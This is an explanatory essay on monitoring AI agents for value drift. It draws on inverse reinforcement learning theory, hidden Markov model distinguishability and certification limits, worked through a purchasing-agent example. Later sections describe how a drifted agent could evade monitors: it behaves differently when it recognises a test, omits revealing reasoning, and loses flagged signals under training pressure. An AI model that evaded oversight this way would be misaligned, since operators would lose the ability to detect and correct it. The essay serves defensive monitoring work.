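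For any policy and any reward, some planner (a rule that maps rewards to policies) produces that policy from that reward. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. An agent that repeatedly picks cheap options could therefore want low costs, or it could want low emissions but systematically misread the figures. It could even want to spend as much as possible and always do the opposite of what it wants.

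The softmax formula shows how the last case arises. Since

exp(βQ) = exp((−β)(−Q)),

reversing every value and making the rationality coefficient β negative leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A monitor that assumes β is positive rules this out, but the observed choices do not.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not reliably identify its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Turning a pair into its reverse takes only a short instruction, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. These results depend on a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

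The claim that sensible explanations are much more complex than useless ones has weaker support. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, citing the variety of human biases and people's disagreements over what counts as rational. It is unclear how far this argument applies to an agent choosing between two suppliers. The result about reversed rewards does not depend on the conjecture.

Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help either, because a planner can be irrational in all of them. This is compatible with Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result because they assume a particular planner. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", beliefs about plausible rewards or reasonable behaviour that do not come from observing the agent.

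The operator of an artificial agent has some advantages over someone observing a person. The operator can tell a copy of the purchasing agent to minimise emissions on one set of orders and cost on another. If the copy does both well, it can read the figures and act on a stated goal. The operator still has to assume that the agent makes choices from a drifted objective in the same way as from an instructed one, but this assumption is explicit and much more plausible than assuming a planner that reverses every preference.

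### A wrong model of the agent

Usually the planner is neither known nor completely unknown, and the model of it is roughly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors in the model still allow a correct inference, given unlimited data.

| The observer's model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
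|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |
| The agent follows the softmax rule | Any true behaviour that tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong rationality coefficient |

Both rows assume that the observer has the right discount rate and understands how actions affect the environment. An error in either can lead the observer to infer a reward whose best policies differ from those of the true reward.

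A monitor with a short list of goals needs a more accurate rationality coefficient, β, than Skalse and Abate's theorem suggests. The theorem tolerates a wrong β because it lets the inferred reward take any size. If the assumed β is twice the true one, an inferred reward half as large compensates. The monitor in the earlier purchasing example had only two goals with fixed values, so a wrong β could not be offset this way, and changing β from 0.5 to 2 moved the probability of drift from 6% to 99.8%.

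A wrong discount rate can make a loyal agent look disloyal. Suppose a low-emission supplier has one item left, and using the alternative would add one tonne of emissions today or five tomorrow. An agent that wants low emissions will save the item for tomorrow if 5γ > 1, where γ is its discount rate. With a rate of 0.9, it therefore uses the alternative today. A monitor that assumes a rate of 0.1 values tomorrow's saving at only half a tonne, so it counts this choice as evidence of drift.

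The 2022 results treat an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is. They remove differences that cannot affect behaviour, scale each reward to length 1 and take half the distance between the two. The result is 0 when both rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the rewards are exact opposites. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the agent can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

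For example, given two offers, one agent might pick the low-emission one 50.5% of the time and another agent might pick it 49.5% of the time. Their choices differ by one percentage point, but each agent slightly prefers a different offer, so their rewards are exact opposites after scaling. Mistaking one reward for the other would be a serious error for somebody who planned to train a new system on the inferred reward. It matters less for a monitor that only predicts the agent's next choice, because both rewards predict a nearly even split.

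An operator can check a model of the agent by using it to predict choices held out from fitting. The best test uses agents whose objectives are already known, because good predictions alone do not show that the inferred reward is right. If the inferred objective changes when the operator tries other plausible values of β and γ, the evidence does not support a firm conclusion about that objective.

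### What a single run can reveal

Even with a correct model, a monitor cannot always tell apart two objectives that produce different behaviour, however long it observes, as Kiefer and Sistla (2016) show in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*. Their models have hidden states that change at random, and each state produces an observation. Two models are distinguishable if, for any error probability above zero, a monitor can identify which one produced a sequence of observations with at most that chance of being wrong.

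They prove that this is possible only if the total variation distance between the two models is 1, where the distance is

d = the largest value of |P₁(E) − P₂(E)|

over every possible set E of infinite observation sequences. At a distance of 1, some set of sequences is certain under one model and has probability zero under the other. An algorithm can check this condition in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the number of hidden states. When the condition holds, the error falls exponentially with the number of observations.

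Suppose the purchasing agent's first order commits the factory to one supplier for the whole run. A drifted agent chooses the cheap supplier with 60% probability, and an undrifted agent does so with 10% probability. Every later order goes to the same supplier, so waiting for more orders gives the monitor no more evidence. The distance between the two models is 0.5, so no monitor's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than 50 percentage points. Flagging every cheap contract reaches this limit, with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

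Repeated runs from the same starting point can distinguish a drifted agent from an undrifted one. If the operator makes 20 copies of the agent just before it signs the contract and lets each choose independently, the copies sign 12 cheap contracts on average if the agent has drifted and two if it hasn't. Raising an alarm at seven or more cheap contracts misses 0.6% of drifted agents and flags 0.2% of undrifted ones. Kiefer and Sistla make the same distinction in general. Any two models that assign different probabilities to some sequence can be told apart with enough independent runs, but not always with a single run.

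The test requires known transition probabilities for both models, and nobody has those for a language-model agent with a web browser. An operator can mainly use the test to check the simplified model that a monitor relies on. If the distance is below 1 even in that model, a longer record from the same run will not make the errors arbitrarily small.

A proof that a monitor is correct has a similar limitation. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, build monitors that provably raise an alarm whenever the risk exceeds a threshold, given a model of the system. In one example, a car's sensor recognises a dry road but reads "icy" both on an icy road and when the car has left the road. After the readings "dry, icy, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 13/22, or 59%. With a threshold of 25%, a correct monitor must raise an alarm,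 although 41% of such alarms will be false. The proof also does not show that the model describes the real car. For a value monitor, "verified" would mean only that it calculates the risk correctly from its assumed pick rates and hazard rate.

### Can a record certify that nothing has drifted?

Li and colleagues make a more sweeping argument in their October 2026 preprint. They define an internal record as everything available to the system, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs. Certification means saying "no drift" on every run without drift and on no other run. The argument has two premises:

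1. Two permitted runs leave the same record, but the agent has drifted in only one of them.
2. The monitor reads nothing except the record.

If an agent's values differ between two runs but the monitor receives identical input, it gives the same answer for both, and that answer must be wrong for one of them. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record. This is true whether the monitor is a simple rule, a language model or a person.

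The logic is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether such a pair of runs exists. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to establish this for each deployment. It is not enough to show that a person set the agent's goal from outside.

One example is a coding agent that must update service A but can reach it only through an alias. The alias leads to A in one environment and to service B in the other. The agent's program, inputs and actions are identical in both, yet only the first run serves the authorised goal. Checking from outside which service the alias reaches removes the problem. Because only the alias's meaning differs, the example does not show that an agent's values can change without a trace. Under the definition of drift used for the purchasing agent, this case would count as a faulty tool rather than drift.

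The premise is easier to establish for a forged instruction. Suppose the purchasing agent receives a message from the head of purchasing's account that puts cost first. She may have written it, or somebody may have taken over her account. The agent's record, including every activation, could be identical either way, but the change is authorised only if she wrote the message and otherwise counts as drift. Somebody could find out which it is by phoning her, but not by analysing the record.

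The premise also holds for many records that are less complete than the one Li and colleagues describe. If a monitor records only which supplier the agent picks, and the new supplier is always both cheapest and cleanest, a drifted agent and an undrifted one can leave the same log. The operator can often tell them apart by logging more of the agent's work or by giving it a choice where the cheapest supplier is not the cleanest. An operator should therefore ask which pairs of runs the monitor could not distinguish, and what information would distinguish them.

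According to Li and colleagues, extra information Z makes a correct verdict possible exactly when no two permitted runs have the same record and the same Z but differ in whether drift has occurred. For the forged message, Z could be confirmation from the head of purchasing. For the false emissions figures, it could be a measurement from an independent laboratory.

The argument rules out perfect certification but not useful statistical monitoring. Suppose 30% of drifted months contain no order on which the objectives disagree, and their records look just like those of undrifted months. A monitor can still catch most drift in the other 70%. To catch any in the remaining 30%, it has to flag undrifted months with the same records equally often. The operator could report the share of drifted months that the monitor can't distinguish, along with its detection rate.

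Another theorem in the preprint is that no algorithm can read every possible program and correctly decide whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time. It does not rule out a guarantee for a limited task, because simulation can check any fixed number of steps in the simplified systems used in the proof.

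Since no check can cover an unlimited future in advance, Li and colleagues recommend bringing in outside information at intervals. If each step is correct with a probability of at least p, given that the earlier steps were, the longest stretch between checks that meets a target τ is

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down,

where τ is the required probability that the whole stretch is correct. With p = 0.99, a target of 50% allows 68 steps and a target of 90% allows only ten. The operator has to measure p against outside labels. A figure based on the monitor's own verdicts would leave out the errors it cannot see.

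### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's reasoning can reveal a motive that its choices do not. But if the reasoning looks harmless, how strongly it suggests that the agent has not drifted depends on how often a drifted agent would have written something revealing.

Suppose a drifted purchasing agent mentions putting cost first on 30% of its orders, and an undrifted one almost never does. An order without this mention has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. If the orders are independent, ten of them have a combined ratio of about 0.03, which is strong evidence against drift. Suppose instead that 30% of drifted agents always mention it and the other 70% never do. Ten orders without the mention then still have a combined ratio of about 0.7, and so do a thousand. The average rate is 30% in both cases, so an operator also needs to know how the rate varies between agents.

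The detection rate is likely to be lower for easy decisions, because the model can make them without writing out its reasoning. A high detection rate for complicated sabotage therefore gives little reason to trust the model's written reasoning about a simple choice, such as one between two prices.

Changing the facts can help test the reason an agent gives for a choice. If the agent says it chose an offer for its delivery date, the operator can give a copy of the agent the same order with the same delivery date for every offer. If the copy still chooses that offer, the agent probably had some other reason, though the delivery date may have been one of several.

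### When a model recognises a test

Tests can give weaker evidence if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose a drifted purchasing agent makes cheap picks 60% of the time in real work but 10% of the time, the same rate as an undrifted agent, when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, its average rate in testing is 35%, and the likelihood ratio of a cheap pick in a test falls from 6 to 3.5. If it recognises every test, the ratio is 1 and passing gives no evidence against drift.

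An agent may behave differently in a test without having drifted. It might, for example, take more care with an unusual order or treat an invented supplier as unreliable. Whatever the reason for the difference, a rate measured in tests may not apply to real work.

The operator can compare the agent's choices in tests with its choices on similar live orders. Naturally occurring conflicts between cost and emissions are especially useful, even if they are rare. If the agent picks the cheap option on 2% of test orders but 30% of comparable live ones, the operator should not be reassured by the test result. If the two rates agree, their agreement supports the test, but only for the kinds of orders compared. Outcomes such as audited emissions and actual spending provide another check, because they concern orders the factory actually placed.

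### When training changes the signal

A signal can also stop being informative if developers train a model to produce less of it. Suppose a judge flags 80% of drifted agents and 5% of undrifted ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. The developer then penalises the model during training whenever the judge flags it.

Flags can become rarer because the model drifts less or because its drifted behaviour no longer produces the text or activations that the judge relied on. Developers cannot tell which has happened from the number of flags alone. If the judge now flags only 6% of drifted agents and still flags 5% of undrifted ones, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 1.2. Choosing between versions of a model by their monitor scores also creates a weaker pressure towards drift that the judge misses.

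As a precaution, the operator can keep some signals out of training and avoid using them to choose between versions. Training on other signals may still affect these if they depend on the same text or activations, so the operator needs to measure the detection rate again after each round of training. This requires cases with labels from outside the monitor, such as records from copies with a known objective. Evidence of better conduct should also come from outcomes. If flags fall by 90% but the share of avoidable high-emission orders stays the same, the training has probably changed the signal more than the behaviour.

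### Combining signals and narrowing the claim

Combining signals can catch drifted agents that one signal alone would miss, if the signals fail for different reasons. Suppose the order record and a judge each miss 20% of drifted agents. If the misses are independent, both miss only 4% of drifted agents. If both depend on the same emissions database and that database is wrong, they miss the same agents, and the combined miss rate stays at 20%. An independent emissions audit could therefore help more than a third model that reads the same log. Adding signals also increases false alarms if any one signal can raise an alarm. If two signals each flag 1% of undrifted agents, the combined rate can be as high as 2%.

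Operators can also make a weaker claim that describes only the agent's choices. Suppose the objectives favored different offers on 40 orders last quarter, both offers were available each time, and the agent chose the low-emission one on 36 of them. The operator can report a rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 97% if the orders are independent. This claim requires accurate supplier data but no theory of what the agent wants.

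The claim "the agent still values low emissions" goes further than a measured rate of low-emission choices, because it implies something about orders the agent has not yet seen. This is the main reason to infer an objective, since the inference could warn the operator before a harmful choice. But the wider claim depends on assumptions about planning, errors and alternative goals that the measured rate does not require, and the operator can make many decisions without it. For example, a 90% rate on steel orders may justify letting the agent keep buying steel without approval, while a person still approves orders for aluminium, which the agent has never bought.
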